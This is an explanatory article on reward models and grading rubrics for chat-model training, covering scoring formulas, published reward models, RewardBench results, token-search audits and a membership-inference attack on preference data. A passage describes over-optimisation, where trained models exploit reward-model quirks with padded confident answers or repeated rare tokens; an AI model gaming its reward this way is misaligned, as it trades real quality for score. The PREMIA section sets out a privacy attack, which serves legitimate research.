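# What publishing a reward model or grading rubric reveals about a developer

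## What are reward models and grading rubrics?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which is higher for the kind of response that raters preferred in its training data. A grading rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points, for scoring a response. Developers of chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude use both to score millions of answers during training without a person reading each one. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

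A reward model or grading rubric reflects many of the developer's decisions about what makes a good answer. Publishing it lets outsiders examine those decisions, but also lets competitors study and use it. How much it reveals depends on how the developer built it and which parts they release.

### From text predictor to chat model

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next fragment of text in a huge body of writing, mostly from the web. The resulting model, called a base model, is not yet an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?", which a freshly pretrained model may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of quiz questions are common online. Researchers also use "base model" more loosely for whatever model a later stage of training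 starts from, which is the useful sense for discussing reward models.

The classic recipe for the next stage comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3 and worked in three steps:

1. Demonstrations. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set had about 13,000 training prompts.
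2. Comparisons. For a set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each. A ranking of four yields six pairs of a better and a worse response, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs.
3. Reinforcement learning. The model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a training algorithm adjusted the model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. This step used no human labels at all.

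Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

The records from the second step are preference data, and they reflect the choice of prompts and the instructions to raters as well as the quality of the responses. Most of OpenAI's prompts came from customers of its API and were filtered for personal information. In the comparison set, 45.6% of prompts asked the model to generate text. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, even if a request might be harmful, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Two raters agreed on a pair about 73% of the time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such data as ground truth, because raters follow particular instructions, judge from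 within a culture, often hurry, and may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

Lambert describes training runs since 2022 that have many more stages, some of which reward outputs that a program can verify, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model mostly on verifiable problems and added preference reward models at the end, alongside more reasoning problems. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. A developer that uses only this method has no reward model to publish or lose, though it still has the preference data.

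### How comparisons become a score

To build a reward model, a developer usually takes a copy of a language model and replaces the part that outputs the next fragment of text with a small layer that outputs a single number, written r. The developer then needs a rule that connects these numbers to the raters' choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B as

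P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the chance that a rater prefers A is about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The penalty for each pair is −log of the probability the reward model assigned to the rater's actual choice. With scores of 1.2 for A and 0.2 for B, the penalty is about 0.31 if the rater chose A and about 1.31 if the rater chose B, so a surprising choice changes the model's parameters more than an expected one.

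The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 6.2 and 5.2 fit the raters' choices as well as 1.2 and 0.2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. Someone who obtains a reward model can use it to compare two answers to the same question, but a score of 1.2 on a cooking question and 0.8 on a legal one is no evidence that the cooking answer was better. The same text treats Bradley–Terry as an approximation of a more complicated process and notes that scores for responses unlike anything in the preference data are extrapolations.

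Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict human choices by splitting their raters into five groups, training models on four and testing them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose choices they had trained on. Both figures are near the rate at which the raters agreed with one another, so much of the remaining error probably comes from disagreement among people.

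### What training against the score does

If the only aim were a high score, training would push the model towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that help nobody and the repetition of rare tokens that raise the score through some quirk. He calls the general problem over-optimisation: the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for peaks and then falls. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the base model. The objective, averaged over prompts x and responses y, is to maximise

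average of r(x, y) − (1/β) · KL(trained model ‖ base model)

KL divergence measures how far one model's output distribution has moved from another's, and is zero when the two are identical. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned from, and that the KL penalty keeps the trained model producing such responses.

This objective has an exact solution. In the form that Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, use, it is

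trained(y | x) = base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. The trained model is the base model with every response reweighted according to its score, and β sets how much the score counts. Suppose that for some prompt the base model produces only two responses, A 20% of the time and B 80%, and that the reward model gives them the familiar 1.2 and 0.2. With β at 0 nothing changes. With β at 1 the trained model gives A about 40% of the time, and with β at 3 about 83%. Actual reinforcement learning only approximates this result, but the formula shows what it is aiming at.

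The convention for β varies between papers. Ouyang and colleagues, Rafailov and colleagues, and Lambert multiply the KL penalty by β instead of dividing by it, so in their notation the solution contains exp(r/β) and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

The formula implies that the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes Z(x) by a factor that cancels out, so the trained model stays the same, as Rafailov and colleagues prove. The trained model depends on both the base model and the reward model, so a rival who applies a developer's reward model to a different base model gets a different assistant, with its own habits wherever the scores are close. The formula can also be used to infer a reward from the difference between a base model and a trained model, so a developer that releases both reveals information about its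 scorer even if it keeps the scorer private.

### Graders that apply written rules

A reward model returns only a number, such as 1.2, so nobody can tell whether the score reflects the answer's accuracy or its length. The second family of scorers uses written criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum of the scores a judge gives the response on each criterion. The judge is usually a language model, called a grader.

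Criteria can be general or specific. Shan and Shao use "constitution" for principles that apply to every prompt, such as honesty, and "rubric" for criteria that fit a particular prompt or field. Lambert reprints a rubric for a prompt in which a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Five of its ten items are tagged "hard rule", including requirements that the response list exactly five artefacts and that each come from a different culture and period. The other five are "principles", such as clear organisation. Language models often write these lists because writing them by hand for thousands of prompts is expensive. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), OpenAI models used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 weighted items for each medical or scientific question.

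The weights are also decisions, and crude ones. The tags in the museum rubric don't set point values, but suppose each hard rule is worth 5 points and each principle 1. A response that breaks one hard rule but is otherwise perfect then scores 25 out of 30, the same as one that obeys all five hard rules but is muddled, padded and dull. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object to summed points for this reason and replace them with a statistical model of how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good responses from bad. With a small model, their method scored 1.7 points higher than a standard one across four sets of tasks, a modest gain.

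*Autorubric* (2026) shows how little it takes to build such a scorer. Its experiment took 402 prompts from an existing benchmark, each with about seven expert-written yes-or-no criteria, and used a Gemini model from Google as the grader to train a small Qwen model from Alibaba. The grading cost about $12. On 81 prompts outside the training set, the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. That gain is somewhat inflated, because the experiment used the same 81 prompts to pick the best version of the model, and the score on the training prompts had begun to fall by the end of the run.

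Reward models and grading rubrics overlap. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model uses a written principle to pick the better of two responses. Those picks become preference data for training an ordinary reward model, so its weights come to reflect the principles. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes "generative" reward models, which write a critique of a response before scoring it.

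Developers combine reward models with written rules because each makes up for weaknesses in the other. Human preference data are expensive. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, while a judgement by a language model costs less than a cent. Preference data also go out of date when the rules change, and they reflect the raters' own assumptions where the instructions were vague. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that some of OpenAI's raters favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is of no use to someone in another country. Correcting this through preference data means paying for new labels, whereas a written rule can be edited. OpenAI therefore added a rule-based score to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

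A drawback of written rules is that someone has to think of them. Much of what users like about an answer is style that is hard to list, and preference data capture it without anyone having to name it. Lambert adds that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while a language model's labels are consistent but may all be wrong in the same way. He reports that companies across the industry still regard human data as a substantial competitive advantage, which is one reason to expect them to be careful about publishing anything derived from it.

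### The parts a developer could publish

A working scorer can therefore have up to six parts, and a developer could publish any of them without the others.

| Part | What it contains | What an outsider still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Prompts, responses and the raters' choices | The base model and training settings that turned them into scores |
| Reward-model weights | The learned parameters, enough to score any response | The prompts, raters and instructions behind the scores |
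| Rule text | The criteria or policies in words | How the grader applies them and how much each one counts |
| Grader prompts | The exact instructions and examples that the grader receives | The grader's actual judgements, and the points |
| Combining numbers | Points for each criterion, and the balance between rules and reward model | The rules to which the numbers belong |
| The grader | The language model that returns the judgements | What the developer asks it to judge |

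The distinction between rule text and grader prompts matters because, as Shan and Shao point out, a prompt's wording, formatting and required output form can change the scores a grader gives. Two companies with the same rule and different prompts therefore have different scorers. The choice of grader matters too. Lambert cites findings that language models are inconsistent judges and favour their own responses over those of other models. Where the grader is a commercial product, as in the *Autorubric* experiment, anyone can rent it, so the developer has only the rule text, the prompts and the numbers to protect.

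### What a scorer carries, and what a rival can do with it

Publishing a scorer can reveal three kinds of information. The first is the preference data, or traces of them, which matters more when the prompts came from customers. The second is the developer's policy boundaries. Mu and colleagues distinguish a content policy, which defines the requests that count as unsafe, from a behaviour policy, which sets out how the model should answer each kind. The third is product priorities, including how long, warm and cautious answers should be, and what gives way when these conflict. Ouyang and colleagues' decision to put helpfulness first in training is one such priority, as is weighting one rubric criterion at five points and another at one.

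A rival can use the scorer as an optimisation target, either by training its own model to score highly or by generating many responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the best score. It can also use the scorer for distillation, which means collecting scores and judgements on a large set of responses and training a model of its own on them. The rival has to be able to keep running the scorer for optimisation, but for distillation it needs only a set of saved outputs.

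How useful a reward model or rubric is for training can differ from how much it reveals about its developer. A rival can train against a reward model for months and never learn who the raters were or what their instructions said. A journalist can learn where the developer draws its lines on self-harm or hate speech just by reading leaked rules.

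## Who has published reward models, and what did they hold back?

According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the main public ranking of reward models had 166 entries by July 2025, and anyone could download most of them. Research groups and smaller companies built most of the leading ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appeared near the top only through chat models that researchers prompted to act as judges.

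NVIDIA is the clearest exception among large companies. It has published the reward models that helped train all three of its Nemotron 3 language models, though some of the data behind them remain private.

### What developers have released

The early releases were preference data. OpenAI released comparisons of summaries in 2020, and Anthropic released comparisons of helpful and harmless responses in 2022. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) took 9,000 test pairs from OpenAI's set and 6,192 from Anthropic's. Researchers still use Anthropic's pairs, as in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026). Anyone can train a reward model on such data, but it would not be Anthropic's own model, and *RewardBench* puts the ceiling on accuracy at 60% to 70% because the raters often disagreed.

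Other developers publish weights but withhold the training data. The InternLM2-Reward models come in three sizes, up to 20 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues describe the models' training set as 2.4 million closed-source pairs, mainly in English and Chinese. DeepSeek had published a paper on a 27-billion-parameter reward model, but in July 2025 Liu and colleagues still listed the model as unreleased and had to leave three of its seven benchmark scores blank.

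Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun, gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million and trained eight reward models on them. Its paper lists the release of the models among its contributions, but not the release of the pairs. *WorldPM* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters trained on about 15 million comparisons from public forums.

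NVIDIA's most complete release came in June 2026. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the technical report on its largest model, lists the reward model for download alongside the base and trained models, so outsiders can compare what the training rewarded with the model it produced. Apertus, a Swiss open-model project, was more open with its data. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the project uses only public training data and has published the preference pairs it constructed.

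| Release | Date | What the developer published | Source of the preferences | Licence or other limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summarisation data | 2020 | Preference data | Comparisons of summaries | Covers one task |
| Anthropic, helpful-and-harmless data | 2022 | Preference data | Comparisons of chat responses | Data only |
| InternLM2-Reward | 2024 | Weights | 2.4 million pairs | Pairs are closed |
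| Skywork-Reward V1 | 2024 | Weights and about 80,000 pairs | Human and synthetic public data | Base models from Meta and Google |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | July 2025 | Weights of eight models | More than 40 public sources | Meta's Llama 3.1 licence on the Llama-based 8B model |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Nano reward model | December 2025 | Weights | NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, part of the LMArena data, synthetic safety data | Apache 2.0 |
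| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Super reward model | March 2026 | Weights | HelpSteer3, part of the LMArena data, newly collected human preferences | Apache 2.0 |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Ultra reward model | June 2026 | Weights | Updated version of an earlier NVIDIA data set | OpenMDW-1.1; NVIDIA promised the updated data for later |
| Apertus 1.5 | October 2026 | Preference pairs, trained model, code | Pairs the developers constructed | Open licences, which vary by data set |

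### Whether the published scorer trained the developer's own model

For most of these releases, the reward model or data set is the product. Skywork's paper is about topping the rankings, and a rival who downloads Skywork's models learns little about any chatbot the company sells. Academics also publish reward models for research, as Christian and colleagues did with the ones from their controlled experiments.

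NVIDIA's releases are more revealing because they shaped models that the company offers to customers. NVIDIA (2026) states in the Ultra reward model's card that it used the reward model to train Ultra with reinforcement learning, and that the reward model began as an early version of Ultra. Given a conversation and two candidate responses, the reward model scores each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and gives the pair a ranking score from 1 (the first response is much better) to 6 (the second is much better).

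The Ultra reward model also accepts written principles. In the model card's example, a user asks about the weather in Los Angeles, and the principle is that the response should state that it has no access to real-time data. Without a principle, the model judges general helpfulness. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), principles like these let NVIDIA guide how the Super model behaves on questions of identity and safety. Anyone who downloads the weights would also need NVIDIA's principles to reproduce the reward model's scores on those topics.

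The reward model was also only one of Ultra's scorers. Training covered reasoning, coding, safety, chat and tasks in which the model acts as an agent, and it used more than ten specialist models as teachers. NVIDIA also published recipes, data and training environments for this work, with limits. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) the company promised to release all data "for which we hold redistribution rights", and the Ultra model card lists private data sets, including coding material from the testing company HackerRank.

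NVIDIA probably loses less by publishing a reward model than a chatbot company would, because it mainly sells chips, and running its Ultra reward model takes at least sixteen H100 chips or eight of a newer type. A company that sells access to a chatbot has more reason to protect whatever makes people prefer its answers.

Human judgements seem to be the hardest part to replace. Liu and colleagues started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on their benchmarks and tested different ways for people to check extra training data. The average rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and two responses, by 1.1 when they also saw notes on the task and a guideline for that particular pair, and by 3.2 under the full protocol, which also let them use search engines and language models. In a related test, filtering by language models alone added 0.1. These are small experiments on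 one stage of the process, but they suggest that the annotators' instructions and procedure matter more than votes alone. A file of chosen and rejected responses doesn't include those instructions or describe the procedure.

*WorldPM* gives another reason to pay for fresh judgements. Its preference models got better at spotting deceptive features as data and model size increased, and the larger models did better on questions with definite answers. Their predictions of subjective preferences showed no such trend, so public data may be a poor substitute for raters who apply a company's own idea of a good answer.

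### How licences and other companies' labels limit reuse

A reward model can inherit licence terms from the language model it was built on. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (2026), a statistics paper that uses Skywork's Llama-based 8B model, lists that model's licence as Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License. Skywork's versions built on Alibaba's Qwen3 scored lower, so a developer who wants the strongest of the eight models has to accept Meta's terms.

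NVIDIA built its Nano and Super reward models from a Qwen3 model as well. It offers the Nano reward model under the Apache 2.0 licence, and *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026), the model card for the Super reward model, lists the same licence. The language models that these reward models helped train remain under an older NVIDIA licence, according to the company's *LLM Info* page.

Preference data are harder to clear for reuse, because each record includes other people's text. LMArena, a website where visitors compare responses from different models, has published about 140,000 comparisons. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* explains that the visitors' prompts are under a Creative Commons licence that requires only attribution, while each response falls under the terms of the company whose model wrote it. Anyone reusing a comparison between Claude and Gemini therefore has to consider both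 Anthropic's and Google's terms. NVIDIA dealt with this by using what *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) calls a "commercially-friendly subset" of the LMArena data.

The judgements may come from other companies' models too. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that INF Tech, another Chinese developer, had OpenAI's GPT-4o label Skywork's 80,000 pairs by how much better the preferred response was. More than 99% of the 40 million pairs in Skywork's second generation contain text written by language models. Claude, GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models wrote the notes and guidelines that accompanied the annotation, and human annotators could consult other models before deciding.

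A bias in Skywork's reward model might come from Skywork's annotators, from a public data set or from GPT-4o, and an outsider couldn't tell which from the weights alone. Public reward models also tend to have similar origins. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had learned from very similar data.

### How RewardBench tests a reward model

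RewardBench, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) launched in March 2024, was the first benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. The reward model scores the two responses separately and passes if the better one gets the higher score, so random guessing gets 50% right. Where possible, the designers chose pairs with a checkable difference, such as a working program and the same program with a bug.

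The 2,985 main items fall into four categories: ordinary chat, hard chat, safety, and reasoning (including code). Some hard-chat items pair a plain correct answer with a polished answer to a slightly different question. Safety items include dangerous requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that contain alarming words. A fifth category draws on older preference data, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and counts half as much as each of the others in the final score.

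Scores rose quickly, and some of the early progress was suspect. Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from its first data set after finding that they overlapped with RewardBench's prompts. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts. About 70% of them are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. In all but one category, each prompt comes with one right response and three wrong ones, which lowers the success rate of random guessing to 25%.

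RewardBench 2 has six categories, and they count equally:

- Factuality (475 prompts) tests whether the reward model notices false statements. Two language models had to agree on which responses were accurate.
- Precise instruction following (160) adds a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u", which a program can check.
- Math (183) uses questions from school to college level, and the researchers checked every item by hand.
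- Safety (450) tests whether the reward model favours refusal or compliance where the benchmark's rules call for it.
- Focus (495) pairs an on-topic response with three that stray from the question.
- Ties (102) asks questions with several correct answers.

In the ties category, a reward model has to avoid strong preferences among equally good answers. Suppose the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, and the model scores red 2.1, green 1.9 and brown 0.4. This is the desired pattern, because the right answers differ by only 0.2 and the lower of them beats brown by 1.5. If red scored 5.0 instead, the model would still rank both right answers above the wrong one, but it would lose credit because the gap between red and green would be larger than the gap between green and brown.

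| | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing rate | 50% | 25% for most items |
| Best score in the benchmark's own paper | 89.0 (ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters) | 84.1 (Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters) |
| Best score that Skywork reports for its own models | 97.8 | 86.5 |

Both Skywork figures in the last row belong to an experimental version that was also trained on discarded pairs with the labels reversed. Newer claims are hard to rank against these figures. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports the highest RewardBench 2 score among the systems it compares, for a scorer that combines a rubric, an overall grade and automated checks. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the ties category, so its averages can't be compared with the official score.

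### Whether a high score predicts a better trained model

Companies use reward models to train other models, but there is little good evidence that a higher score on the original RewardBench leads to better trained models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after training. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that an increase from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench came with no consistent improvement on seven newer benchmarks.

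Malik and colleagues tested their benchmark, RewardBench 2, in two ways. In the first, Ai2's 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven existing tests, and each of 113 reward models picked the one it scored highest. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score correlated strongly with the quality of the responses it picked, at 0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

They then used 17 of the reward models for reinforcement learning on the same Tülu model. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version that Ai2 had trained directly on preference pairs, without a reward model, averaged 60.3. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores as far apart as 49.8 and 68.5 produced models that scored close to 60.3.

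A mismatch between the reward model and the trained model mattered much more. Results fell sharply when the reward model had started from Meta's finished Llama chat model instead of Tülu, though both descend from the same Llama base model. They also fell when the reward model had learned from a different mix of prompts. Several of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve Tülu. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model instead of using the downloaded model, so a release of weights without data is less useful than its ranking suggests. Their training experiments used one modest-sized starting model and only reward models that split text into fragments the same way, so the finding may not hold for every combination.

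### What the rankings miss about closed developers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are not known to have trained their current chat models with any of the leading reward models in the two RewardBench papers or in Skywork's comparison. A company missing from these rankings may still have published a reward model, but the rankings don't measure the scorers these companies use in production.

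On RewardBench 2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5, both below Skywork's much smaller model. The researchers prompted these chat models either to pick the best of four responses or to rate each one, and reported whichever method worked better. Google and Anthropic may train with reward models that are built differently and use private data, so the result isn't evidence that Skywork's reward model is better than theirs. Both companies have also released stronger chat models since the 2025 ones tested here.

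RewardBench 2's safety scores depend on whose policy counts as correct. The researchers adapted an existing classification of requests, wrote rubrics for GPT-4o to apply and checked the items by hand. They tried to avoid requests on which users might reasonably disagree, but a company that refuses more or less often than these rubrics recommend could still lose points for applying its policy consistently.

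The RewardBench categories don't cover agents that operate a computer either. *OSReward* (2026) tests models that judge such agents' work, and closed models lead. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 89.7% of cases correctly, just under the 90% or so that developers commonly want before using a scorer in training. The larger open models came within four points of Claude's score, and the order at the top changed under a different measure of accuracy. Here too the closed entries are general models acting as judges, so the scorers these companies use in training remain untested.

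## What do a reward model's weights reveal about the preference data?

Several developers have published a reward model's weights but kept the preference data private. An outsider who downloads such a model might try to learn the raters' general tendencies, whether a particular conversation was in the training set, and the text of the training examples. A rival might want to know whether the raters liked long answers, while a customer might want to know whether the developer trained on her conversation.

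The best evidence is about what a reward model's weights reveal of general tendencies in the preference data. These results are hard to interpret because the tendencies may come from the language model that the reward model was built on. Researchers have also studied whether someone can detect that a particular example was in the data or recover its text, but mostly by testing the language model that training produces, so the risk of publishing the reward model is partly guesswork.

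### Scoring every one-word answer

A reward model will score any response, and if the responses are short enough, a researcher can try all of them. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did this with open reward models in four steps:

1. They picked ten models from RewardBench's ranking in January 2025, with between 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. Four started from Google's Gemma 2 and six from versions of Meta's Llama 3.
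2. They wrote a prompt that calls for a brief value judgement: "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"
3. They gave each reward model this prompt with every possible one-token response. A token is a word or fragment that the model treats as a unit. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3 about 128,000, including words in many languages, pieces of computer code, emoji and blank space.
4. They sorted the tokens by score and examined the top and bottom of each list.

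They call this an exhaustive token search. They also asked finished chat models the same question, and the tokens those models were most likely to produce were mostly common words such as "The" and "A". A different prompt might have worked better, but on this test the reward models gave a clearer picture of values than the chat models.

The lists differed a lot, even between two models from the same developer. The model built from Gemma ranked "LOVE", "felicity", "wonder" and "HOPE" near the top, along with "sonder", the realisation that every stranger's life is as complex as one's own. The model built from Llama ranked "freedom" first and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma model ranked slurs and words for violence lowest, while the Llama model's lowest-ranked entries were mostly code fragments. Christian and colleagues interpreted the Gemma pattern as a sign of training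 for harmlessness and the Llama pattern as a sign of training for helpfulness.

The researchers took their human baseline from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. It had collected 1.8 million comparisons of about 7,500 items, including gravity and sliced bread. They compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. Pairs of reward models averaged 0.55, while reward models averaged only 0.29 with the human ranking. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. All ten scored high on the same benchmark, so a high score doesn't rule out unusual preferences.

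The scores also depended on the wording of the question. When the prompt asked for the best thing ever, nine of the ten models separated positive words from one another more sharply than negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing ever, five models separated negative words more sharply. Many tokens scored badly as answers to both questions, and a few evasive ones, such as "depends", scored well on both. An outsider who tries only one wording and assumes that low scores mean dislike could misread a model. Christian and colleagues suggest that the usual instruction to raters, to pick the better response, may leave reward models less precise about how bad a response is.

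The most worrying results concern words for groups of people. "Homosexuals" had one of the lowest scores in the Llama model's vocabulary. EloEverything's visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the reward models ranked it around 6,600th on average. In a separate search for short strings with extreme scores, "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" prompts.

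Christian and colleagues think the likely cause is that such words appear more often in unsafe or rejected responses, so the model learns to score the words themselves low. They also acknowledge that poor documentation of the training data makes it hard to attribute a model's behaviour to particular choices. EloEverything's visitors aren't a representative sample of people. The low scores could affect a chatbot trained with these models, but they are weak evidence about what the raters thought of anyone.

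### How much of this comes from the base model?

In the 2025 paper, common English words tended to score higher than rare ones, and for many of the models this remained true after the researchers accounted for common words being more positive. Raters aren't asked to reward common words, and Christian and colleagues suspected that the preference came from the base model, which had learned word frequencies from its pretraining text.

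In their 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues tested how much the base model matters. They gave the same ten reward models an expanded set of 54 questions, half asking for the greatest thing and half for the worst, in various wordings. They then used lists of words that psychologists had sorted into categories. "Agency" words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual achievement, while "communion" words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

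The Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern flipped on the negative questions, as it should if the difference reflects values and not just familiarity with certain words. The effect size (Cohen's d) was between 0.40 and 0.43, so the group averages differed by a bit less than half a standard deviation and the two groups overlapped heavily. The difference is easier to see among the ten highest-scoring tokens, where the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

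The language models that the reward models started from already had the same split. Llama gave relatively more probability to agency nouns and Gemma to communion nouns, in both their pretrained and chat versions.

Comparing existing reward models can't rule out that the developers who chose Gemma also used different data. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from a Llama chat model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma one with 2 billion, using the same settings and preference data for both. They trained one pair on Skywork's 77,000 public comparisons and others on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection.

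The gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models was widest at the start of training. On Skywork's data it narrowed over the first few thousand steps, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Switching to the other data set made little difference, but adding more data helped, and the two models were close after roughly 100,000 pairs. More data may not close the gap for other base models. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. A published pair of Llama and Gemma reward models, trained by other researchers on more than 630,000 pairs, also differed widely, though their training method deliberately preserved more of the base model.

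These results undercut part of the earlier interpretation. The two reward models that disagreed about love and freedom came from one developer, who used the same preference data for both. A difference in the developer's safety goals therefore can't explain why one list ended in slurs and the other in programming code. The lists more likely differ because of the base models, which also differed in size.

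Suppose a company's reward model leaks, and a journalist runs the token search and finds "freedom" at the top. The company might have hired raters who value independence, or the model might have inherited the preference from Llama. To tell these apart, the journalist would have to run the same search on the base model, or on reward models that other people built from the same base, and attribute only the remaining difference to the company. This is feasible for Skywork's reward models, which started from public models, but harder when a developer starts from an unreleased model of its own, as NVIDIA did with an early version of Ultra.

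The base model explained only a little over a quarter of the variation in how similarly the ten models ranked tokens. Reward models also pick up habits, sometimes crude ones, from their preference data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied two sets of human preferences and measured counterfactual memorisation, which compares how a model handles an example with and without having trained on it. They found that reward models memorise shortcuts peculiar to a data set, such as which language model wrote a response and how the researchers sampled users. On unseen pairs, the models relied too heavily on simple features that correlate with human preference, including length and compliance with the request.

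An outsider could test for some of these habits. Scoring a short and a padded version of the same answer would show whether a reward model favours length. Scoring answers from several chatbots might show whose style it had learned to favour. The outsider would still need to compare the results with the base model, and would learn more about how the developer collected its data than about anyone's deeper values.

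### Can an outsider tell whether a given example was used?

Membership inference can confirm a suspicion that a company trained on text the attacker already has, such as a user's conversations or answers from a competitor's chatbot, but it can't reveal any other text.

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed an attack for preference data, which they call PREMIA. They first circulated the work in 2024, and its targets are small models by today's standards. The attack examines the trained model, not the reward model, and assumes that the attacker can also run a reference model, such as the base model. For a prompt x and a response y, the attacker calculates how much more likely the trained model is than the reference model to produce that response:

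ratio(y) = trained(y | x) / reference(y | x)

To score a whole preference pair, the attacker subtracts the ratio for the rejected response from the ratio for the preferred one. If the trained model is 1.8 times as likely as the reference model to write the preferred response and 0.6 times as likely to write the rejected one, the pair's score is 1.2. A pair that the developer never used might have ratios of 1.1 and 0.9, for a score of 0.2. The attacker guesses that pairs scoring above some threshold were in the training data.

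Feng and colleagues measured the attack's success by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen training example than to a randomly chosen example from outside the training data. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They compared models trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model, with models trained against a reward model using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, an open model from the French company Mistral. The preference data were answers from the programming site Stack Overflow, where the answer with more votes counted as the preferred one.

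| What the attacker tests | Trained directly on the pairs (DPO) | Trained through a reward model (PPO) |
|---|---|---|
| The preferred answer | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| The rejected answer | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| The whole pair | 0.93 | 0.52 |

The attack on DPO also worked fairly well with an imperfect reference model. For two sizes of OpenLLaMA, another open model, the AUROC for whole pairs was above 0.9 with the proper reference model and between 0.86 and 0.88 with the other size as the reference.

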